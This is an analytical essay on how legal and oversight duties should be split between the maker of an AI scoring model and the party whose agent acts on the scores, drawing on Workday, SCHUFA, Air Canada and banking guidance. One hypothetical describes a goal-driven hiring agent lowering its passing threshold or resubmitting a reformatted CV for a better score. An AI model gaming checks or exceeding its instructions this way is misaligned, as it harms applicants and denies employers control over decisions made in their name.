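# Where oversight obligations should sit when one model scores and another acts

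## How a scoring model and an acting agent are joined

Many organisations now pass decisions through two AI systems in a row. The first, a scoring model, produces an assessment, such as a risk score, a label, a ranking or an alert. The second, an acting agent, acts on that assessment. For example, a moderation model labels a post as a breach of the rules, and other software removes the post and suspends the account. Similarly, a fraud model flags a payment, and an agent blocks the card. Different companies often supply the two systems, and a third runs them. When the arrangement harms someone, it isn't obvious which part should have been tested beforehand or which company should be held responsible.

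Engineers call this arrangement a compound AI system. In *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025) define it as a system that handles AI tasks through several interacting components, a definition they credit to Zaharia and others. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) uses a narrower definition, which requires a large language model (a model that learns from text and produces text) combined with external components and an overall design, so fine-tuning a model on its own doesn't count. The broader definition suits two-stage decisions better because many scoring models are not language models.

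Lee and colleagues also give a simple formal description, a graph of nodes and arrows. Each node *i* computes *Y*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ; *Θ*ᵢ), where *X*ᵢ is its input, *Y*ᵢ its output and *Θ*ᵢ its parameters, which can be numbers (a model's weights) or text (a prompt). Each arrow has a condition, and one node's output becomes the next node's input only when that condition holds. In the two-stage case, the scoring model is one node and the acting agent is another.

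A rule like "reject anyone below 60" could be the condition on the arrow, a line in the agent's prompt, or part of the scoring model, which would then report only "pass" or "fail". Someone who scores below 60 gets the same rejection in all three cases, but a test of the scoring model covers the rule only in the third.

### One decision from start to finish

Consider a hiring pipeline, "pipeline" meaning the two systems and everything between them. A scoring firm sells a model that ranks job applicants. An agent firm sells software that reads the ranking and sends out rejections or interview invitations. Under the agent sits a general-purpose model, one able to do many tasks inside many products, and a developer supplies it. An employer buys the scoring model and the agent, connects them, and runs the whole on its own vacancies. (The EU AI Act sorts such companies into providers, who develop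 or market a system under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally.)

An applicant uploads a CV. The employer's recruitment system sends the CV and the job posting to the scoring model as input, and the model returns a score, say 58 out of 100. The employer has set a threshold of 60 and instructed the agent to offer interview times to everyone at or above it and decline the rest. So the agent emails the applicant a rejection and closes the application. The email is the only one of these steps the applicant sees. The process is probably recorded in separate logs. The scoring firm records the input and the score, the agent firm records the prompt and the email, and the employer records the outcome. Unless the three records share an identifier, nobody can easily match them afterwards.

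The handover is the point where the score passes from the scoring model to the acting agent, along with the threshold, format and instructions that govern its use.

Candidate Skills Match, a tool from the HR software company Workday, resembles the scoring half of this pipeline. It extracts skills from a job posting and an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or as "pending" or "unable to score". These details come from *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in which job applicants allege that Workday's tools discriminate against them. No court has found that they do. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Workday says employers may enable, disable, use or ignore the tool.

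The parties in the Workday case dispute where scoring stops and acting starts. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes filings of 10 November 2026 in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The judge had earlier taken a broader view of what it means to take part in a decision, though only in letting the case proceed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) contrasts Workday's alleged role with that of a spreadsheet. An employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and filter out those over forty has made the decision alone, whereas the applicants allege that Workday's tools recommend some people and reject others. One applicant says he applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within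 the hour, which the judge thought enough to support an inference that software had made the decision. In 2025 she added that taking part in a decision is a broader idea than automatic rejection, so the claim could go forward even if an employer always played some part in the outcome.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI that analyses and presents information, leaving a human to decide (at least in theory), from AI that makes a decision and carries it out without human approval. An agentic system pursues a goal set by its user, but it chooses the means, can call on other AI systems and tools, and acts directly on outside systems. If the employer tells the agent to fill ten interview slots by Friday, it might lower the passing score when too few candidates reach it, or reformat a CV and submit it for a second score. A test built around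 a fixed path from score to email will not cover these steps, because nobody wrote them down in advance.

### Who can see and change what

| Party | Sees | Can change | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring firm | Its training data, its model, its own test results | The model, the scale of the score, the guidance to customers | How the agent uses a score in a given case |
| Agent firm | Its prompts, the agent's tools, its record of actions | The agent's standing instructions and permissions | Why an applicant got a particular score |
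| Developer | The general-purpose model and its known weaknesses | The model's training and built-in limits | That the model is screening job applicants at all |
| Employer | Vacancies, applicants, settings, who gets the job | The threshold, which features run, whether a person reviews | The inside of any of the models |

This division is typical. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, observe that each company in an AI supply chain can generally see and control only the components it manages. They argue that publishing a model's weights doesn't solve this, because the software around the model can stay closed. Reed and colleagues add that knowledge and opportunity tend to lie with different organisations. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use the models. The companies in the middle customise the models in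 the settings where harm occurs, but are often smaller and less technically capable. The organisation that uses the system understands its own purposes best, but may never hear about a weakness that someone upstream has already found.

Information therefore has to travel both ways. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, argues that organisations using AI need to know how their suppliers built it and need a channel for reporting problems to whichever supplier can fix them. The Workday litigation suggests how far practice can fall short of this. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, reports that applicant data sits in separate, password-protected customer accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it from freely accessing. Elletson (2026), in *Atty-Client Privilege Shields Bias-Testing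 Data In Workday Suit*, reports that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data in the lawsuit because attorney-client privilege covers it. Strydom advises customers not to count on Workday's tests. As a result, a pattern could run across hundreds of employers without any of them, or Workday, seeing it.

Any rule that names "the component" or "the system" will mean different things to different firms because, as Neumann and Singh point out, one company's component is another's application. The ranking model's maker sees it as a finished product with data feeds, filters and a model inside it, while the employer sees it as one part among several. If a law requires each firm to test its own system, each will run a different test.

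### What to test, and who carries the duty

People who argue about oversight of these pipelines often confuse the question of what to test with the question of which company must act or pay. A component evaluation tests a single model on its own, against its specification. An end-to-end evaluation measures what the whole pipeline does to applicants. An integration audit examines how the components, the surrounding systems and the people who use them work together.

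What should be evaluated and who should be responsible for the evaluation are separate questions. A regulator could require the employer, who built neither model, to commission an evaluation of the ranking model alone. It could also require the scoring firm to show how its rankings behave inside a typical customer's pipeline. People usually confuse the two questions when they go from "the fault is in the model" to "the model's maker is responsible", which may well be right but needs an argument.

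At a hearing in the Workday case, the judge posed a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. The filter would be easy to detect by giving the tool matched CVs that differ only in the college, but it is hard to decide who bears the duty. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employer would fail unless the employer knew. The judge concluded that unless the law also reaches an employer's agents, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

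"Duty" also covers several different jobs. Someone has to test the system before launch and again after changes. Someone has to document what a score means and what it is not fit for. Monitoring means watching results in use, and it can fail simply because data is missing. The Workday case is largely about age, but Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery contained no ages. Logging means keeping enough of a record to reconstruct a single decision. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Bot Mutiny reports that Workday says "there is no evidence" its AI features ever scored the overwhelming majority of them. Whether or not that argument succeeds, a decent log would show who was scored.

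Human review means a person with the time and authority to overturn a result. Reed and colleagues warn that reviewers may drift into rubber-stamping, which would meet the duty only formally. The applicant may also be owed an explanation, but an agent built on a language model is an unreliable source for one because, as the same paper notes, its account of its own reasoning may not be true. Unlike the other duties, compensation comes after the harm, and the law could place it on a company with none of those duties simply because that company can pay or insure.

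Alignment evaluations are a form of testing, and they cover less than the name might suggest. They check whether a model behaves as its makers or users intend. For example, they test whether it follows instructions, respects its limits when a shortcut would finish the task sooner, reports honestly on what it did, and behaves the same way when nothing suggests that anyone is watching. Neumann and Singh place tests of alignment with stated values among the evaluations of foundation models (their term for general-purpose models), as distinct from audits of finished applications. Alignment evaluations are useful for the hiring agent, but an agent that follows instructions to reject everyone below a badly chosen threshold can pass all of them. For the ranking model, the nearest equivalent is to test whether the score tracks ability to do the job or only something that correlated with it in the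 training data.

### Three kinds of failure

Sometimes the score is wrong. The applicants suing Workday allege that some of its algorithms learn only from a company's existing employees, which would favour people who resemble them. If a ranking model did that, an agent that followed its scores exactly would repeat the error in its rejection emails. A component evaluation of the ranking model would be the natural way to catch it.

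At other times the score is right and somebody misuses it. For example, the scoring model may correctly label an applicant "pending" or "unable to score", neither of which is a judgement on the applicant. An instruction to invite applicants labelled "strong" or "good" and decline everybody else would still make the agent reject that applicant.

The hardest failures are those in which each part meets its specification but the combination still does harm. Suppose the scoring firm promises an accurate score within a day, and immediately issues a provisional score that it revises as certificates and references arrive. The agent firm promises every applicant an answer within an hour. Both firms keep their promises, but the agent rejects applicants whose papers come in late because it relies on their provisional scores, and their files are already closed when the better scores arrive. Neumann and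 Singh describe a similar chain in a workplace chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier reports a mental-health crisis, and a passing complaint becomes a formal report. They argue that an audit of the finished application might detect that something had gone wrong without showing how the components produced it. Tests of each component separately might find no problem.

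Whether a case counts as misuse or as a harmful combination depends partly on the documentation. If the scoring firm's guidance had warned customers never to act on a provisional score, the late-papers case would count as misuse, and the blame would shift towards whoever ignored the warning, even though the software and the harm would be the same.

People have responded to these difficulties with four positions on oversight. Some would put the main duties on the maker of the score, because one flawed model can mislead every customer who relies on it. Others would put them on the party that acts, because a score harms nobody until someone acts on it. A third group wants regulators to treat the pipeline as one system, test it end to end and make one party answerable for the result. A fourth wants law or contract to divide the duties at the handover, with each side owing the other specified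 information and answering for what it controls.

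## The case for duties on the maker of the score

People who would put the main duties on the maker of a score usually argue from what the maker knows. The maker chose the training data and what the model should predict, and can rerun the model on altered inputs to see what changes the result, while its customers receive only the score. A bank that suspects that frequent house moves lower a credit score can look for the pattern among its own applicants, but it can't inspect the model, and a small lender may never see enough applicants to tell a pattern from chance. The maker can test for the effect directly by changing only the address history and comparing the scores.

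A duty on the maker also protects more people, because one scoring model can feed many pipelines. Suppose ten employers each screen applicants with a model that wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in five. If the ten models err independently, a qualified person who applies to all ten has a chance of 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million, of ten wrongful rejections. If all ten employers use the same model, and it always scores the same CV the same way, the chance is one in five. The average number of wrongful rejections is two out of ten in both cases, so no employer would notice anything odd in its own error rate. But with the shared model the errors all fall on the same people, who can't get past the first screen anywhere. (Real cases lie somewhere in between, since vacancies and settings differ.)

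Sharing a model can also harm employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), proved that firms competing for the same candidates can make worse hires overall when they all adopt one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the judgement each would otherwise have used. Each firm still has a reason to adopt it, so leaving the matter to employers won't necessarily solve the problem.

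The applicants suing Workday cite testimony from a Workday witness that employers received more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That figure gives an idea of the scale, but it covers every application, whether or not an AI feature scored it. Workday also denies that there is a single model to blame. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says that two different companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. If Workday trains its tools on each employer's existing workforce, as the applicants claim and Workday disputes, two employers could get different errors from the same method.

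The remaining argument is that a decisive score leaves little for anyone else to decide. In the hiring pipeline described earlier, the agent rejects everyone below 60, so a score of 58 determines the outcome. People who favour duties on the acting party emphasise that the employer chose the threshold, but the EU's highest court has accepted the argument for credit scores.

### SCHUFA and the decision in two halves

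SCHUFA is a private German company that sells banks and other businesses information about consumers' creditworthiness. To estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan, it places them in a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group did. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman known in the court papers as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong.

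SCHUFA told her the score, 85.96% according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that it only sent information to its business partners, who made the actual decisions about contracts. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret the law.

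Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Such decisions are allowed where a contract requires them, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Even then the person gets safeguards, which under the contract and consent exceptions include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. Other articles entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

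In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the duties that come with one. The Court set out three conditions: there must be a decision, automated processing alone must produce it, and its effects must be serious enough. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability that someone will pay. SCHUFA did that calculation automatically. On the effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low.

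Under the narrower reading, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. She might demand one from the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't have the information. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22. A business could do so by buying the automated part of a restricted process from another company.

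A bank employee's involvement does not necessarily free the maker of the score from Article 22 of the GDPR. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, writes that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan. Before the judgment, she says, companies generally understood that Article 22 did not apply if a human took the last step. Since the judgment, the maker of the score can't rely on that employee, because the employee had no part in calculating the score.

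Whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score is a question of fact, and the Court gave no percentage. In the evidence before it, low scores led to refusals, but nobody had found that high scores secured loans. On that reasoning, a score can be decisive even if it only rules people out. An employer that rejects everyone below 60 draws strongly on the score for those people, even if it interviews the rest with great care and gives the score little weight at interview. The law firm Matheson, in *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR*, expects the ruling to reach suppliers in recruitment, healthcare and insurance, but says that a score to which the customer gives little weight arguably falls outside it.

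Under the judgment, SCHUFA's scoring is lawful only if one of the exceptions applies, and the most likely one was a German statute on credit scoring. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about that statute because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation, and the CJEU left that court to decide the question. The CJEU also accepted that the bank's refusal might itself be an automated decision, so the maker's duties may be in addition to the bank's.

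### What the maker has to explain

The next case concerned what those duties require. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had found her not creditworthy enough. The data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic involved. The firm had already told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. An Austrian court ruled against the firm in 2019, but the city authority in charge of enforcement decided that the firm had already said enough.

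The customer went back to court. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the information the firm gave her, including her score, showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had led to her being treated as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the firm's information was factually wrong. A court-appointed expert thought the firm should hand over her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

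The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data, but it did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the case, suggests telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If the maker claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

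This supports putting duties on the maker, because only the maker can rerun its model with a different address or age. But while Dun & Bradstreet could work out what would have raised her score, it would also need the operator's threshold to say what would have got her the phone contract. Her high disclosed score could have meant that the firm gave her the wrong information, as the Vienna court suspected, or that something went wrong between the score and the refusal. To find out which, somebody would have to compare the score the firm disclosed with whatever the operator received.

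EU lawmakers may loosen Article 22. The European Commission's package of amendments dates from November 2025 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). It would restate the prohibition as a list of cases in which companies may automate a decision, and would let them claim that a contract requires automation even if a human could have made the decision. The changes have not passed. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported the next day that negotiations with the other EU institutions were still to come. On 17 November, Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) still described the amendments as planned. The Commission's draft would make more automated decisions lawful, but it keeps the word "decision", so the SCHUFA reading of that word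 would probably survive.

### A biased step inside a fair result

American employment law had faced a related problem forty years earlier. Connecticut required state employees to pass a written exam before they could be permanently promoted to supervisor. Of 48 black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%). From those who passed, the state promoted 11 black candidates (23% of the original 48) and 35 white candidates (14% of the original 259). Black candidates therefore passed the exam at about two-thirds of the white rate but were promoted at 1.7 times the white rate.

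Four black employees who had already been working provisionally as supervisors sued after failing the exam. The state argued that its "bottom line" was fair because black candidates as a group had done better than white ones. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence by five votes to four in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that the statute protects each individual's opportunity, and that promoting other black candidates did nothing for the four the exam had excluded. The state could still defend the exam by showing that it measured the ability to do the job.

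Justice Powell, dissenting, thought this incoherent. The employees had brought a disparate-impact claim, which challenges a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than another. He argued that such a claim rests on group statistics, so a court shouldn't ignore the group's final result. He also warned that employers might give up testing or turn to quotas. His point about coherence has some force, but in a two-stage pipeline the majority's approach catches a first-stage effect that his would miss. If the exam were a scoring model and the later selection an acting agent, a component evaluation would reveal the exam's disadvantage to black candidates, but an end-to-end evaluation of final promotion rates would show none.

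Congress dealt with the choice of unit in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A person bringing a disparate-impact claim must show that each particular practice they challenge causes the disparity. But if they can show that the elements of the employer's decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

In AI hiring, whether the separability rule leads a court to examine the scoring step alone or the whole pipeline would depend heavily on the employer's records. If the employer keeps every score alongside every outcome, an expert can calculate how each group fared at the scoring step. But if an agent takes in the score, the CV and a recruiter's notes and returns only a rejection, there may be no intermediate result to examine, and the applicant can argue that the steps are inseparable.

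*Teal* supports testing the scoring step separately. But Connecticut ran both the exam and the promotions, so the case did not address whether a separate company can be held responsible for the scoring. *Mobley v. Workday* raises that question.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its AI hiring tools and got none of them. Federal discrimination law applies mainly to employers and employment agencies, and a software vendor isn't obviously either. The court dismissed his first complaint, which called Workday an employment agency. He then added two theories, that Workday was the employers' agent and that it was an indirect employer. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting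 him.

In July 2024 the court accepted the agent theory. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, according to a summary of the ruling by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The judge, Rita Lin, also relied on an earlier appeals court decision that an agent can be independently liable if the employer has delegated functions that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants is one of those functions. She contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet, which is not an agent because nobody has delegated responsibility to it, according to another law firm, Seyfarth, citing the opinion. Judge Lin again rejected the employment-agency theory, since Mobley had found the vacancies himself, and didn't need to rule on the indirect-employer theory. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has adverse effects does not amount to intent,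 but she allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed.

The American agent theory also covers the maker, but it applies a different test from SCHUFA. The European test depends on how heavily the customer relies on a score, which becomes clear only from what the customer does with it. Under the agent theory, what matters is which job the customer handed over. A vendor can often tell that from its own product, because if the software can reject people, some customers have presumably let it.

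In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over forty and invite them to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she saw the critical issue as whether Workday's system had a disparate impact on these applicants, which common evidence could settle however much weight each employer gave the recommendations. A few weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. That order didn't repeal the statutes, so private suits like Mobley's could continue.

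In September 2026 the applicants asked the court to certify class claims. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the age group as well. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday pointed to the applicants' own declarations, which describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. But people who join a lawsuit about rejection have been rejected, so one would expect their accounts to be similar whether or not the features made a difference. The same pattern among all applicants would be good evidence that the features made little difference. A fair comparison would need outcomes for everyone who applied, hired or not, broken down by group. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

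### When the duty depends on the customer

The maker can object that its duties seem to depend on conduct it can't see. Genicot makes this point in a Verfassungsblog essay, though he welcomes the SCHUFA ruling. If one bank refuses everyone below a cut-off while another treats the same score as one factor among many, the score would be a decision at the first bank but not at the second. Yet the GDPR requires the agency to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know which bank will use the score or how. Landlords, employers and insurers may also use it later for their own purposes.

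Workday makes much the same argument under American law. It says that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge separately for each job whether Workday acted as an agent.

A made-up example supports the complaint. Suppose hiring scores follow a bell curve in each of two groups of applicants, with an average of 60 in group A and 55 in group B and a standard deviation of 10 in both. For any threshold *t*, the ratio of the groups' pass rates is *R*(*t*) = P(score ≥ *t* | B) ÷ P(score ≥ *t* | A). As a rule of thumb, US enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of disparate impact.

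| Customer's threshold | Group A passing | Group B passing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 69% | 0.82 |
| 60 | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 70 | 16% | 7% | 0.42 |

The model is the same in every row, but an employer with a threshold of 50 satisfies the rule of thumb and one with a threshold of 60 fails it badly. If the maker were responsible only for final outcomes, its compliance would depend on the threshold each customer chose.

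Still, the maker can produce the table without watching the slider. It can calculate the ratio at every threshold before it sells anything, and tell customers that in this example the ratio drops below 0.8 at a threshold of about 51. It can also check whether the five-point gap reflects ability to do the job. On the numbers alone, I think this is the best reply to the objection for any duty to test and warn, because such a duty concerns how the score behaves across its foreseeable uses, which the maker can study in advance.

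The reply is weaker where applicant pools differ. A hospital's applicants may not resemble the people in the maker's test data, in which case the hospital's ratio won't match the table. The maker would need its customers' results to find out, but it could ask for them in its contracts, so not knowing is partly its own choice.

Courts and commentators have also looked for legal tests that depend less on the customer. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, whatever the buyer does with it, and points to American credit-reporting law as a model. In June 2026 Judge Lin took a similar approach to the applicants' claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that she rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were. She relied on a 2023 California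 Supreme Court decision under which an agent is "directly liable" for its own regulated activities on the employer's behalf. The applicants must still prove that Workday carried out such activities, but they needn't first prove a case against each employer.

Genicot's solution would require an agency to have a legal exception even for scores that customers barely look at, because Article 22 begins with a prohibition and every score would count as a decision. An unconditional duty makes more sense for testing, documentation and explanation, which add to the maker's work but don't stop it from selling the score. It seems reasonable for the prohibition itself to keep depending on how the customer uses the score. A maker couldn't avoid it with a contract clause telling customers not to rely on the score alone, because the SCHUFA test depends on what customers actually do.

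Some duties remain hard for the maker to fulfil under any of these tests. If OQ asks for a human to intervene, SCHUFA can have an employee check her data and correct her score, but it can't make the bank reopen her application. The bank may also refuse her again for reasons SCHUFA doesn't know.

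## The case for duties on the party that acts

People who would put the main duties on the party that acts argue that a score causes harm only when a bank, an employer or their software acts on it. The acting party can usually decline to act, do something milder, or undo the action afterwards. SCHUFA can correct a score, for example, but only the bank can grant the loan.

The acting party also chooses the threshold, and often nobody else has the information to choose it well. Suppose a fraud model gives each payment a probability *p* of being fraudulent. Stepping in saves a loss *L* if the payment is fraudulent and costs *C* if it is honest, so it is worthwhile when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*). Say the loss is €500. If the bank only texts the customer to ask about the payment, a false alarm might cost €1 in annoyance, so the threshold is about 0.2%. If the bank freezes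 the account of someone who is abroad with no other card, a false alarm might cost €300, and the threshold rises to 37.5%. A payment with a 10% chance of fraud therefore justifies a text but not a freeze. The model's maker can't work out the right threshold because it doesn't know which action the bank will take.

The formula needs accurate probabilities, which are the maker's job to provide. But it also suggests why a bank might need a legal duty as well as good information. Most of the €300 cost falls on the customer, so a bank that counts only its own costs, perhaps €20 for handling the complaint, would freeze accounts once the probability reached about 4%.

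The employer or bank is also the company that the affected person knows. A rejected applicant can send the employer a missing certificate, but has probably never heard of the scoring firm. And an employer that notices something wrong can switch the tool off the same afternoon without affecting any other customer. (Article 26 of the EU AI Act relies on this when it requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems and suspend them if necessary.)

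### Safety and context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a more general version of the argument. They claim that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their main example is a phishing email, which may only tell the reader that a deadline is near and ask them to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, and the language model that wrote the email has no access to it. To stop the model from writing phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing ordinary ones too. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners.

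A scoring model has no information about how its scores will be used. A score of 58 does little harm if a recruiter reads every CV and uses the scores only to decide which to read first, but it does a lot of harm if an agent rejects everyone below 60. The model's input is identical in both cases, so training can't teach it to tell them apart.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. If a hiring model scores two equally able groups five points apart, that gap is in the model no matter how an employer uses the scores.

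They also don't put all the responsibility downstream. They call the allocation of liability for misuse "extremely messy", want anyone who hosts a model to monitor for misuse and report it, and think developers should morally bear some of the costs. Their argument is therefore mostly about where to test and defend, and someone who accepts it could still make the developer pay.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. That seems right for two-stage decisions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor again placed the main defences against misuse downstream of the model.

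### How American banks answer for bought-in models

American bank supervisors adopted a version of this position well before the current debate. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. It covered models that banks bought as well as those they built. The supervisors traced model risk to two main causes, errors in the model and misuse by the bank, so even an accurate model could carry high risk if a bank misused it.

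For models bought from vendors, the main rule was that "Banks are expected to validate their own use of vendor products." A bank was to require evidence from the vendor of how it had developed the model, test results, and a clear statement of where the model might fail. It was also to expect the vendor to keep monitoring performance and to tell its clients the results. The bank itself was to check whether the vendor's data represented its own customers well, justify any changes it made to the settings, and compare the model's predictions with what later happened to its own loans.

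If the vendor kept its code secret, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on benchmarking against other models. That works when the bank can run invented applicants through the model, but less well for a credit agency's score, which the bank receives already calculated for a real person.

In April 2026 the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It still applies the same principles to vendor models, even when the vendor withholds code, data or methods. But it is less strict, because it is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of a model leads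 to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The revision also excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. Suppose a lender's credit model passes a score to an agent built on a language model, which then declines anyone below a cut-off. The guidance covers the credit model but not the agent, and the cut-off on its own probably doesn't count as a model. A validator should still ask how the lender uses the score, but the guidance mostly covers the model that produces the score, not the agent that acts on it.

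In November the OCC (2026) addressed that gap with a framework for its examiners on AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". The framework lets examiners judge risk by the possible consequences, how much agency the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This is close to the view that risk comes from acting. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks.

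The Federal Reserve's 2023 *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* restates banks' existing duty to operate safely and lawfully, whether they do the work themselves or a third party does it.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

A Canadian tribunal applied the same idea to a company's dealings with a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website which stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused.

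In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its website chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

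The customer didn't need to know who had built the chatbot or why it gave the wrong answer. That is a big advantage of putting the duty on the company that deals with the public, because someone with a C$650 claim can't afford to trace a fault through a supply chain.

The Air Canada case is weaker support for putting *all* the duties on the party that acts. No supplier took part, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a supplier should share the cost. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. And the mistake was easy to catch, because Air Canada could have asked its chatbot about bereavement fares and compared the answer with its own web page. An employer can't check a ranking of applicants that way, because it has no list of correct scores to compare it with.

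### New York City's audit law

New York City put the duty to audit hiring tools on the employers and employment agencies that use them. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, they may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

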